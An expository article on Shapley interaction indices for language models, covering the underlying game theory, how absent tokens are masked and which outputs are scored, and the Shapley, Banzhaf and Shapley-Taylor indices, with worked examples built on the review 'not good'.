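# Shapley interaction indices for tokens and components in language models

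## From a prompt to a game: Shapley values and what they hide

Shapley interaction indices measure how much a group of inputs jointly affects a model's output, beyond the inputs' separate effects. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies what players can gain by acting together. Researchers now use them on language models, where the "players" may be two words of a prompt or two components inside the network.

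Shapley interaction indices extend the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, traces the first attempt to score pairs of players to Guillermo Owen. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered Owen's index some twenty years later, and Grabisch then extended it to larger groups. Machine learning researchers first used the Shapley value to explain predictions one input at a time, and turned to interactions when single scores proved too coarse.

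### Turning a prompt into a game

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. To classify a film review, one can put the review in the prompt, ask whether it is positive or negative, and compare the next-token probabilities of the two answers. The log-odds of the positive label are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". Log-odds of 0 mean that the two answers are equally likely. Log-odds of 2 mean that "positive" is about 7.4 times as likely as "negative", or 88% against 12% if no other answer is possible.

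Log-odds have no upper limit, which makes them suitable for studying joint effects. A probability already at 95% can rise by at most five percentage points, so a second word of praise would seem to add almost nothing, simply because of the scale.

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. For a prompt, the players can be its words or longer pieces of text. A coalition is then the set of pieces kept in the prompt while the rest are absent, and v(S) is a number computed from the model's output on what remains. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses single words as players for film reviews and whole sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles. Players can also be things other than pieces of the input text. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses five components of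 an agent's scaffolding, the apparatus around a language model that lets it work as an agent, which gives a game with 2⁵ = 32 coalitions.

An invented review of two words, "not good", will serve as the example from here on. Suppose that the model gives these values:

| Words present | v(S): log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 50% |
| "not" | −0.5 | 38% |
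| "good" | 2 | 88% |
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 | 18% |

Game theorists usually require that v(∅) = 0, since an empty coalition earns nothing. But a language model given an empty prompt still returns a number, which may not be zero. We can either subtract that number from every v(S) or keep it as a constant.

### The Shapley value

Dividing the −1.5 between the two words is awkward because the effect of each depends on whether the other is already in the prompt. Adding "good" to an empty prompt raises the log-odds by 2, but adding it to "not" lowers them by 1, from −0.5 to −1.5.

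The Shapley value takes an average. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe it as a random process: draw an ordering of the players at random, add them one by one, and credit each player with the change in v at the moment it arrives. A player's Shapley value is its expected credit. (The ordering governs only who arrives when. The words keep their places in the sentence.) With two words there are two orderings. "Not" earns −0.5 if it arrives first and −3.5 if it follows "good", which makes −2 on average; "good" earns 2 or −1, which makes 0.5. For n players the formula is

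φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition T that does not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of T arrive before i.

Four axioms single out this average from every other way of dividing the credit. *Linearity*: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, each player's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in those two. *Symmetry*: two players that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same score. *Dummy*: a player that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero. *Efficiency*: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), here −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. (Some accounts count only three; the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry folds the dummy condition into efficiency.)

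Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from efficiency: a user who wants to know where a prediction came from likes to see the parts sum to the whole. In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) give efficiency as the reason machine learning practitioners usually prefer the Shapley value to the Banzhaf value, which gives the same weight to every coalition a player might join.

### What the two scores leave out

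In the table, "not" alone barely matters, "good" alone is strongly positive, and the verdict turns negative only because the two words appear together. A reader who saw only the Shapley values, −2 for "not" and 0.5 for "good", would wrongly infer a strongly negative word next to a mildly positive one.

The discrete derivative measures that joint effect directly. For a pair it is

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither) = −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2 + 0 = −3.

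If the two words acted independently, their combined log-odds would be −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, but the model gives −1.5, which is 3 lower. Each word's contribution falls by the same amount when the other is present, from 2 to −1 for "good" and from −0.5 to −3.5 for "not".

The Shapley values split this −3 equally between the two words. The score of "not" is its solo effect plus half the interaction, −0.5 − 1.5 = −2, and the score of "good" is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The −3 cannot be recovered from these two scores. Suppose that in a second model "not" alone gives −2, "good" alone gives 0.5 and the pair gives −1.5. This model has the same Shapley values, but its discrete derivative is 0 because the effects simply add. The Shapley values therefore don't distinguish a model that handles negation from one that merely counts "not" as a bad word. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*,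 Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) show more generally that individual Shapley values cannot reveal whether a model relies on separate effects or on complicated interactions. A player can even score zero while taking part in several interactions, if their signs differ.

A game with v(∅) = 0 has 2ⁿ − 1 values that can vary freely, so any method that returns only n scores, not just Shapley's averaging, must lose information in general when n exceeds 1. If there are no interactions, the Shapley values are exactly the solo effects and nothing is lost. But we cannot tell from the scores alone whether there are interactions.

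For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", Kang and colleagues report that methods that score words individually attribute positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails". Someone checking the model with those scores might conclude that it treats "fails" as praise, when the praise comes from the double negative. Dhamdhere and colleagues propose negation as a test of a network. They argue that it should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that the network needs fixing if no such interaction is detectable.

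### Positive and negative interactions

A positive discrete derivative means that two players add more together than they add separately. The clearest case is when each player has an effect only if the other is present. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the example "He is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" together push the output towards the meaning "beginner", and masking either word removes this joint effect. If neither word alone changed the score for "beginner" and the two together raised it by 3, the discrete derivative would be 3 and each word would have a Shapley value of 1.5.

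A negative discrete derivative can arise from redundancy. In the review "superb, brilliant", for example, the log-odds might be 0 with neither word and 2 with one or both. The discrete derivative is then 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. Each word receives a Shapley value of 1, although deleting only one of them would not change the log-odds.

"Not good" also has a negative derivative, but the reason is that "not" reverses the effect of "good", not that the words are redundant. Telling the two cases apart requires the values of v as well as the sign. A redundant pair scores about as much as one of its members alone, whereas "not good" scores below both of its members.

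The sign of an interaction also depends on which label we score. If we score the log-odds of "negative" instead of "positive", every number in the review examples changes sign, so "not good" has an interaction of +3 and the redundant words of praise have +2. It is therefore safer to compare an interaction with the solo effects than to read its sign alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for a model of house prices and found that most of the influential pairs were substitutes, which they suspected was due to correlation between the features. For example, when the predicted price was below average, the solo effects were negative and the interactions were positive.

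### Larger groups and the Möbius coefficient

In a longer prompt, a third word can change how two others interact. Suppose the review is "not just good", which scores 2.5, and "just" has no effect unless both other words are present. The discrete derivative of "not" and "good" is then 2.5 − (−0.5) − 2 + 0 = 1 with "just" in place, and still −3 without it.

The discrete derivative of all three words is the difference between these two numbers, 1 − (−3) = 4. It does not matter which word one treats as the newcomer; starting from "just" and "good", and then adding "not", also gives 4. For a group S of any size, in the presence of a set T of other players, the definition is

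Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L),

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S. A zero needs care here. If the third word were a neutral one such as "film", the three-way derivative would be 0 while "not" and "good" went on interacting as before. Fujimoto and colleagues accordingly read a zero as the absence of a *simultaneous* interaction among all the members, which leaves room for interactions among some of them.

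When T is empty, the discrete derivative of S is its Möbius coefficient, a(S), which game theorists also call the Harsanyi dividend. In "not just good", the coefficient is −0.5 for "not", 0 for "just" and 2 for "good". It is −3 for the pair "not" and "good", 0 for each pair that includes "just", and 4 for all three words together.

Add up the coefficients of all the subsets of any coalition S and the result is v(S):

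v(S) = Σ a(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including the empty set.

For "not good" this gives 0 − 0.5 + 2 − 3 = −1.5, and for the whole review it gives 2.5. The sum equals v(S) because all the other terms cancel. For each subset R of S, the expanded sum contains v(R) once for every set T that contains R and is contained in S. The sign is plus if T has an even number of members outside R and minus if it has an odd number. If R is smaller than S, we can choose a player in S that is not in R and pair each T without that player with the same set plus that player. The two copies of v(R) in each pair have opposite signs, so they cancel.

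The coefficients are thus a complete redescription of the game. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, treat them as one of several interchangeable ways of writing down v, and their conversion formulas also show exactly what the Shapley value does with the information: it splits each coefficient equally among the members of the group,

φ(i) = Σ a(S) / |S|, summed over all groups S that contain i.

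"Just" therefore receives 4/3, about 1.33, although it has no effect alone or with any one other word. "Not" receives −0.5 − 3/2 + 4/3, about −0.67. This figure combines a weak effect alone, a reversal and the undoing of that reversal.

### Three choices behind every score

Anyone computing interaction scores for a real prompt has to decide what it means for a word to be absent, which index to use and how to estimate it. The invented example stipulated what the model returns for "good" without "not". With a real model, someone must choose what replaces the missing word, and a different choice gives different values of v and perhaps a different number in place of the example's −3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley value attribution. Their survey covers scores for single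 features, but interactions have the same problem because they are sums and differences of values of the same v.

"Not" and "good" interact at −3 in one context and at 1 in another, so giving the pair a single score means choosing an index, which is a rule for weighting the contexts. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) stresses that linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency fix a unique score for single players, but that many indices satisfy the natural extensions of these axioms to groups. The choice of index is also separate from the choice of how to represent an absent player. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that, in removal-based explanations generally, any way of removing features can be combined with any way of summarising the results.

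An exact calculation needs v for every coalition, which takes 8 model calls for three words but more than a million for twenty. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, describe the usual alternative, which is to run the model on a fixed number of coalitions and infer the scores from those. For all but short prompts, a reported interaction is therefore an estimate, and its error depends on the method and the number of coalitions used as well as on the model.

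## What counts as an absent token, and which output is scored

Researchers remove a word from a prompt by editing the text, changing the embeddings (the lists of numbers a model converts its tokens into) or cutting the connections between tokens. Each method gives the model a different input.

### Deleting a word or filling its place

The simplest way to make a token absent is to delete it. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) joins the remaining tokens and sends the result to the model. This adds no artificial symbols, but it moves every later token to an earlier position and makes separated words adjacent. If we delete "just" from "not just good", the model receives "not good", which means nearly the opposite. The interaction of −3 between "not" and "good" when "just" is absent is therefore measured on a phrase that the review did not contain.

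Deletion can also break up a unit of meaning. In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) study language models that classify table rows written as text, with fields such as "age:50". Removing only the "5" might leave an age of 0, and the model's response to that would tell us little about how much age matters. They therefore make each field a player and delete it whole, leaving the surrounding instructions unchanged.

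Editing the text can also change how the tokenizer divides it into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measures this in language models of DNA by replacing the letters of a sequence with N, one at a time. In DNABERT-2, whose tokens can span several letters, replacing 20 to 50 letters makes the token sequence 1.28 to 1.67 times as long. HyenaDNA uses one token per letter, so its sequence keeps its length. A change in DNABERT-2's output therefore reflects the new division into tokens as well as the lost letters, unlike a change in HyenaDNA's output.

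*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the token in place and blocks attention to it, so that information from the token doesn't reach other positions. This avoids shifting positions or creating new token boundaries. The block has to apply while the model processes the prompt as well as while it generates the answer, because otherwise later tokens in the prompt will already contain information from the blocked one.

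A filler token also keeps the other tokens in their places. Developers use padding tokens to make the texts in a batch the same length, and normally set the model to ignore them. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) puts padding in the middle of a passage and leaves attention to it switched on, so the model has to process a token it would normally ignore. *XU-RS* (2026) sets the token's embedding to zero without changing the sequence length or the attention settings, but the zero embedding is still an input, and one that ordinary text does not normally produce.

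Another option is to replace the token with a real word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAgent, a method that tries several plausible alternatives for each token and measures how the output changes. The text stays natural, but the new word has its own meaning. If "bad" replaces "good", the score measures a change from praise to criticism, not the absence of praise.

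### Is a mask token neutral?

Many studies of Möbius coefficients replace each absent word with a special mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) both defend this choice in the same words, saying that it cancels the word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". Out-of-distribution inputs are unlike the training data, and a model's output on them may be erratic.

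The defence would be reasonable for BERT, which learned by predicting words hidden behind a mask token. Most generative models learn only to predict the next token, and their training text contains no mask token. In the prompt-sensitivity study, "mask token" means the unknown-word token for Llama 2 and Mistral, a reserved token for Llama 3, and the end-of-text token for OLMo 2 and most of the Qwen models. Masking "green" in "He is a green hand" with an end-of-text token puts a document boundary in the middle of the sentence. *Jacobian Scopes* aims to avoid end-of-text fillers because they can act as attention sinks, positions that draw attention whatever their content. Its filler for Qwen is still an end-of-text token, because Qwen uses the same token for padding and the end of a text.

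In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are all out of distribution for standard models. Their remedy is to train the model on masked text, so Steerling-8B learns by restoring tokens that have been replaced with a mask token. In this kind of training, the masked share can range from none to all of the text, which matters because Shapley methods use coalitions of every size. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, so they have an interest in the comparison. Still, their point about training objectives is hard to dispute, and it means that the claim of an artifact-free mask is unsupported for the generative models in the prompt-sensitivity study.

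### How a baseline creates, erases or reverses an interaction

Take a model whose output is the product of two numbers, f = x₁·x₂, and let b₁ and b₂ be the baselines that replace them. The output is x₁x₂ with both players present, x₁b₂ with only the first, b₁x₂ with only the second and b₁b₂ with neither. The discrete derivative is

x₁x₂ − x₁b₂ − b₁x₂ + b₁b₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂).

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, derive the same expression for a model that also has separate effects, which drop out. With x₁ = x₂ = 1, three choices of baseline give three different answers:

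| Baselines (b₁, b₂) | Both present | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The model and the input are the same in every row. In the second row, the baseline for x₁ equals its actual value, so masking it has no effect and the interaction disappears. In the third row, masking raises x₁ instead of lowering it, which reverses the interaction's sign. If the model only adds its inputs, however, the interaction is zero for every pair of fixed baselines.

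The same thing can happen with language models, even though word embeddings have many dimensions and the models are not simple products. Replacing "superb" with "great" removes very little, and replacing it with "awful" removes more than the word contributed. Even for tabular data, where zero, the mean and the median all look like natural baselines, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the choice among them can fundamentally change the attributions.

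Some masking errors cancel when interactions are computed. If each masked token shifts the output by c, whatever else is in the prompt, every single-player score is wrong by c. A pair's discrete derivative is unaffected, because the two coalitions with one masked token subtract 2c and the coalition with two masked tokens adds 2c back. Errors that are not additive can create false interactions. If one masked token shifts the output by c and a second causes no further shift, the pair acquires a false interaction of −c. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a visual example in which blacking out several neighbouring regions of an image creates a black line, a new pattern to which the network may respond.

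### Learning the baseline from the model

Ren and colleagues propose choosing the baseline that explains the model's outputs with the fewest large Möbius coefficients. They argue that we cannot judge a baseline by its appearance, because one that looks strange to us may have no odd effect on a particular network, and a blurred image that looks empty may still contain usable information.

Their reason is that a wrong baseline splits one interaction into several. Suppose f = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4. With baselines of 2 and 3, masking either input makes f zero, so the only non-zero coefficient is w, for the pair, and each input has a Shapley value of w/2. With baselines of 1 and 1, the constant is 2w, the coefficients of the single inputs are −4w and −3w, and the pair's coefficient is 6w. These terms still sum to w, but the Shapley values are now −w and 0, so one input appears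 to work against the output and the other seems irrelevant.

Ren and colleagues show that wrong baselines turn an interaction among many players into many interactions among fewer players. They therefore adjust the baselines by gradient descent to shrink the players' marginal contributions to small coalitions, rather than count every coefficient, which would take exponential time.

The criterion only makes sense if many inputs share one baseline. For a single input, the simplest explanation comes from a baseline equal to that input, because masking then changes nothing and every interaction is zero. A shared baseline avoids this because it cannot equal all the inputs at once.

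In a test on 100 synthetic functions whose correct baselines were 0 or 1, the method recovered at least 98% of the baselines. On another set of synthetic functions, it gave correct Shapley values for every input, compared with 83% for zero baselines and 66% for one version of conditional sampling. These are good results, but the "correct" answers come from the same principle of simplicity that the method uses. Ren and colleagues also measured the ratio of interaction strength that remained in partly masked images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 0.12 for learned baselines, 0.40 for conditional sampling and 0.66 for zero baselines. This comparison also favours the method somewhat, because its training reduces such effects.

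The experiments cover images, tables and synthetic functions. For text, one could learn an embedding from a large collection of prompts to represent an absent token. This would still assume that the baseline with the simplest explanation is the one that removes the word. A model may use many interactions, and a criterion that rewards simplicity would then hide some of them.

### Conditional or independent replacement

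We can draw many replacements for the missing words and average the outputs, instead of using one fixed baseline. *Independent* replacement draws words without regard to those that remain in the prompt, while *conditional* replacement draws only words that are likely given those that remain.

Independent and conditional sampling can give very different results for a phrase like "San Francisco". If we mask "Francisco" and sample independently, the model may receive "San table". If we mask either word and sample conditionally, the sampler will often restore it. Suppose that the full name raises some output from 0 to 2 and that the sampler always restores the missing word. Then v is 2 with both words, 2 with either one and 0 with neither, so the interaction is −2. The words appear redundant because each predicts the other, regardless of how the model combines them.

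Supporters of conditional replacement object to inputs like "San table". Fumagalli and colleagues explain that independent sampling breaks the dependencies between features, so it tests the model on kinds of input that were rare or absent in its training data. The model's output on these inputs may have nothing to do with how it handles real text.

The argument against conditioning is causal. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, attribute it to Janzing and colleagues, who hold that removing a feature is an intervention and should break its connection with the remaining features. Conditioning preserves that connection, so they consider it fundamentally wrong. Lundberg and Lee, who popularised Shapley values in machine learning, chose independent sampling because it is easier to compute.

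A model that only adds its inputs shows what is at stake. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where each input has mean 0 and variance 1, the two are jointly normal, and their correlation is ρ. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ is missing, the expected value of x₂ is ρ, so v(first) = 1 + ρ. By the same reasoning v(second) = 1 + ρ when x₂ = 1. The interaction is

2 − (1 + ρ) − (1 + ρ) + 0 = −2ρ.

At a correlation of 0.5 this gives −1, although the model has no interaction, while independent replacement gives 0. Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with four features. The fourth played no part in the target, but when the correlations were 0.9, conditional replacement gave it as large a solo effect as the others.

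Conditional scores therefore describe what we can predict about the model's output from the remaining words, including what we can infer from them about the missing words, while independent scores describe how the model's output changes when we change its inputs. To find out whether a model handles negation, we need independent scores, because conditional scores can show an interaction that exists only in the statistics of the language. But independent scores may rely on inputs so strange that the model's response to them is meaningless, and nobody has a general way to rule this out.

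The dispute also applies to models trained with a mask token. A model that has learned perfectly to predict text with gaps assigns each possible word its average probability over everything that could fill the gaps. This is conditional replacement when the scored output is a probability. Such a model has been trained on masked inputs, but its interactions will also include correlations between words.

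Sampling also takes more model calls. A fixed baseline needs one call per coalition, so a three-word prompt with eight coalitions needs 8 calls. Averaging over 20 replacements per coalition raises that to 160.

### Measurements on current models

*Jacobian Scopes* compares two fillers on generative models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. Its benchmark masks the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, first with zero embeddings and then with padding, and records the effect on the output. Under padding, one of the paper's own methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and on LLaMA and Qwen the ranking relative to the competing methods stayed the same. This is evidence that the choice of filler does not change which method is best. It is weaker evidence that individual scores are stable, because a method can remain the best at finding influential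 tokens while the interaction of a particular pair changes size or sign. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* cautions that the results of such benchmarks depend on how the tokens are removed and that methods should be compared under identical perturbations.

*XU-RS* sets the embedding of the highest-ranked token to zero and measures the change in the model's uncertainty. To remove the disturbance that a zero embedding typically causes, it subtracts the average change from zeroing 20 randomly drawn tokens of the same question. One could adapt this control to interactions by comparing a pair's discrete derivative with those of random pairs from the same prompt. One could also repeat the calculation with a second filler. If the sign changes with the filler, the interaction reflects the masking more than the words.

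### Probabilities, log-probabilities and log-odds

Even with the masking settled, the size and sign of an interaction depend on the scale of the output. Suppose that each of two words raises the log-odds of a label by 2, and that together they raise it by 4:

| Scale | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
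| Log-probability | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.46 |

(The last column uses unrounded values.) The words act separately on the log-odds scale but look redundant on the other two scales, which have an upper limit. Conversely, probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 have no interaction, but the matching log-odds have one of about +0.50.

The best scale depends on the purpose. Log-odds make a zero interaction easy to interpret, because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale under Bayes' rule. Probability is better for measuring how often a decision would change. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, note that many attribution studies use the probability of the output, while the prompt-sensitivity study uses the log-odds of the correct token against all others. Interactions from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

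A label's probability may also be spread over several tokens, such as "Yes" and "yes". Chaudhary and colleagues add up the probabilities of the matching tokens among the ten most probable, then rescale the labels' totals to sum to 1. Otherwise, masking a word could seem to change the model's answer when it only changed the capitalisation.

The output for an empty coalition is not necessarily neutral either. Fumagalli and colleagues applied a sentiment model, with scores from −1 to 1, to the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The full sentence scored about 0.81, but the model gave 0.54 with every word masked. Under efficiency, the values for the words and their interactions sum to only the difference of 0.28.

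### Scoring a whole answer

When a model writes a paragraph instead of choosing a label, v(S) still has to be one number. One solution is to keep the answer to the full prompt fixed and measure how probable the model finds that same answer when part of the prompt is missing. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

log p(answer | S) = Σ log p(yₜ | S, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

By linearity, an interaction for the whole answer is the sum of the interactions for its tokens, so it can be traced to specific parts of the answer. The score involves no randomness because the model evaluates a given text instead of writing a new one. But the score depends on exact wording. If removing a word makes the model more likely to produce a paraphrase of its first answer than the answer itself, the likelihood of the first answer falls even though the meaning hasn't changed.

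Horovicz and Goldshmidt instead generate a new answer for each coalition and compare it with the original. They turn both answers into TF-IDF vectors, which count words and give more weight to rare ones, and compute their cosine similarity. The result is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for answers with no words in common. This works even when a model's probabilities are unavailable, but word overlap is a crude measure of similarity in meaning. "The treatment is safe" and "The treatment is not safe" share most of their words, while an answer and its paraphrase may share very few.

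For classification, Chaudhary and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for all the labels given S with those given the full prompt. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, rescaled so that v(S) is 1 when the distributions are the same and 0 when they do not overlap. For the invented review "not good", their formula gives 1 for both words together, about 0.97 for "not" alone, 0.61 for "good" alone and 0.92 for neither. The interaction is about +0.34, whereas the log-odds of "positive" gave −3. The sign differs because this value function measures closeness to the model's prediction for the full review, which was negative. With more than two labels, the score also doesn't show which label the model shifted towards, since a shift towards any other label lowers it.

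Sampling also adds noise. Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same coalition can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some Shapley axioms can then fail. For example, a word with no influence may receive a non-zero score because two random answers differed. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) therefore compares whole distributions of answers before and after a small change to a token.

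This noise affects interactions more than single scores. The discrete derivative of a group of s players combines 2ˢ values of v. If each value has an independent error with variance σ², the derivative has variance 2ˢσ², which is 4σ² for a pair and 16σ² for a group of four. Averaging k answers per coalition divides the variance by k but takes k times as many model calls. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes the randomness. But a tiny change in the probabilities can still change the wording of the answer, and a similarity score will register that as a large effect.

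## How the indices are defined

Once we have decided how to mask a word and which output to score, every coalition has a value. An interaction index combines a group's discrete derivatives in different contexts into one score. In "not just good", for example, the pair "not" and "good" has derivatives of −3 and 1, depending on whether "just" is present. The four Shapley axioms do not determine how to weight the contexts, and Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) regard the definition of a unique Shapley interaction index as an open question in *SHAP-IQ*.

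### Why the four axioms leave a choice

Tsai and colleagues state the axioms for a maximum order k, the size of the largest group that receives a score. Linearity is unchanged. Symmetry requires that two players with the same effect on every coalition be interchangeable in any group. Dummy requires that a group score zero if it contains a player that never changes the value. Efficiency requires that the scores of all non-empty groups of up to k players add up to v(N) − v(∅).

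These axioms leave open how an index shares out a joint effect. The simplest joint effect is the *unanimity game* of a set T, whose value is 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Any game v is the constant v(∅) plus a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by its Möbius coefficient a(T). By linearity, how an index shares out the one unit of value in each unanimity game therefore determines the index for every game.

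If only single players receive scores, there is no freedom. Outsiders get nothing by dummy, the t members of T get equal scores by symmetry, and the scores add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets 1/t. Sarpong and Commey set out this argument because later characterisations reuse it. It breaks down once pairs receive scores too. If each member of T gets q and each pair of members gets p, the axioms require only that

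t·q + [t(t − 1)/2]·p = 1,

which is one equation with two unknowns. For three words it becomes 3q + 3p = 1. We could give each pair 1/3 and the single words nothing, or each pair 1/2 and each word −1/6. We could even give each word 1/3 and the pairs nothing, which ignores the interaction altogether. The four axioms allow all of these.

Linearity, symmetry and dummy do fix the general form of an index. As Grabisch and Roubens showed in 1999, it must be a weighted sum of discrete derivatives,

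I(S) = Σ m(s, r) × Δ_S v(R),

where the sum runs over every set R of players outside S, and the weight m depends only on the sizes s and r of the two sets. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the index is an average of the group's joint effect over contexts.

These weights translate directly into shares of the Möbius coefficients. A coefficient a(T) enters the discrete derivative of S only in contexts that contain the rest of T. "Just", for example, brings in the three-word coefficient of 4 and so turns −3 into 1. The share of a(T) that S receives is therefore the total weight of the contexts that contain the other t − s members of T. Thies and colleagues use this form to treat many indices with a single algorithm:

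I(S) = Σ q(s, t) × a(T), summed over every set T that contains S.

The indices differ only in the share q.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

In *An interaction index for multichoice games*, Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018) restate the axioms that Grabisch and Roubens used to characterize the Shapley interaction index uniquely. Linearity, symmetry and dummy apply to groups, but efficiency applies only to single players, whose scores are their Shapley values. Under a further axiom, the *recursive axiom*, for any member j of a group, the group's interaction equals the interaction of the remaining members when j is always present, minus their interaction when j is always absent. The Shapley values thus determine the scores of pairs, which determine those of triples, and so on.

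For "not" and "good", the axiom compares two Shapley values of "not". If "good" is always present, "not" contributes −3.5 when it arrives before "just" and 0.5 when it arrives after, which makes −1.5 on average. If "good" is always absent, "not" contributes −0.5 either way. The interaction is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1. In general,

I(S) = Σ [ r! (n − r − s)! / (n − s + 1)! ] × Δ_S v(R).

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure. Fuse the members of S into one artificial player, put the players in random order, and take the discrete derivative of S in the presence of whoever comes before the artificial player. "Just" comes before the fused "not" and "good" half the time, so the score is the average of −3 and 1. The share follows from the same picture. After the fusion, T consists of t − s + 1 players, and a(T) counts only if the fused player arrives last among them. The share is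 therefore

1/(t − s + 1).

A pair gets half the coefficient of a triple and a third of the coefficient of a set of four.

Grabisch and Roubens offered a second recursive axiom, which Ridaoui and colleagues report is equivalent to the first when linearity, dummy and symmetry hold. Under this axiom, the interaction of a pair is the Shapley value of the two words fused into one player, minus the Shapley value each word would have if the other did not exist. In the example this gives 0.5 − (−0.5) − 2 = −1 again. This version is perhaps easier to defend, since it measures how much more the two words are worth as a unit than apart.

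The Banzhaf value started as a measure of voting power. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, explain it as the probability that a member casts the vote that turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight:

I(S) = Σ Δ_S v(R) / 2^(n − s).

Any given outside player is present in half of the contexts, so the other t − s members of T are all present in a fraction

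1/2^(t − s)

of them, and this is the share that S receives.

The recursive axiom also holds here, but it starts from Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. In place of efficiency, the Banzhaf value satisfies *2-efficiency*: if two players merge into one, the new player's score is the sum of their old scores. For example, if a tokenizer splits a word into two tokens, the word's Banzhaf value as a single player is the sum of the two tokens' values as separate players. The Shapley value doesn't guarantee this. In the three-player unanimity game, each player's Shapley value is 1/3, but if two players merge, the new player gets 1/2 instead of 2/3. Tsai and colleagues extend 2-efficiency to groups: the score of a group that includes the merged player is the sum of the scores of the two groups formed by replacing that player with one of the original two.

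Neither index depends on the maximum order of the explanation, so a pair has the same score whether the explanation stops at pairs or also includes triples.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues dropped the recursive axiom and required efficiency for groups instead. This left the choice described above open, so they added the *interaction distribution axiom*, under which any proper subset of T smaller than the maximum order scores zero in the unanimity game of T. With a maximum order of 2, a joint effect of three words must therefore go to the pairs and not to the single words.

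Under the resulting index, a group smaller than k simply gets its own Möbius coefficient, I(S) = a(S). For a group of exactly k players,

I(S) = (k/n) × Σ Δ_S v(R) / C(n − 1, r),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The formula scores a pair by averaging its discrete derivative over random orderings of all the players. In each ordering, the derivative is taken in the presence of the players that come before both members of the pair. The words of "not just good" have six orderings. In two of them "just" comes first, and the derivative of "not" and "good" is 1. In the other four, "not" or "good" comes first, so no word precedes both and the derivative is −3. The pair's score is therefore (2 × 1 − 4 × 3)/6, or about −1.67. The scores of the single words are their solo effects of −0.5, 0 and 2.

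The orderings also show why the scores add up to the total. Suppose that T has at least k members. In a given order, its coefficient counts only for the k members that arrive last, because all the others must already be present. Each order thus awards the whole of a(T) to exactly one group of size k. All such groups are equally likely to be the last, so each receives

1/C(t, k),

and smaller groups receive nothing.

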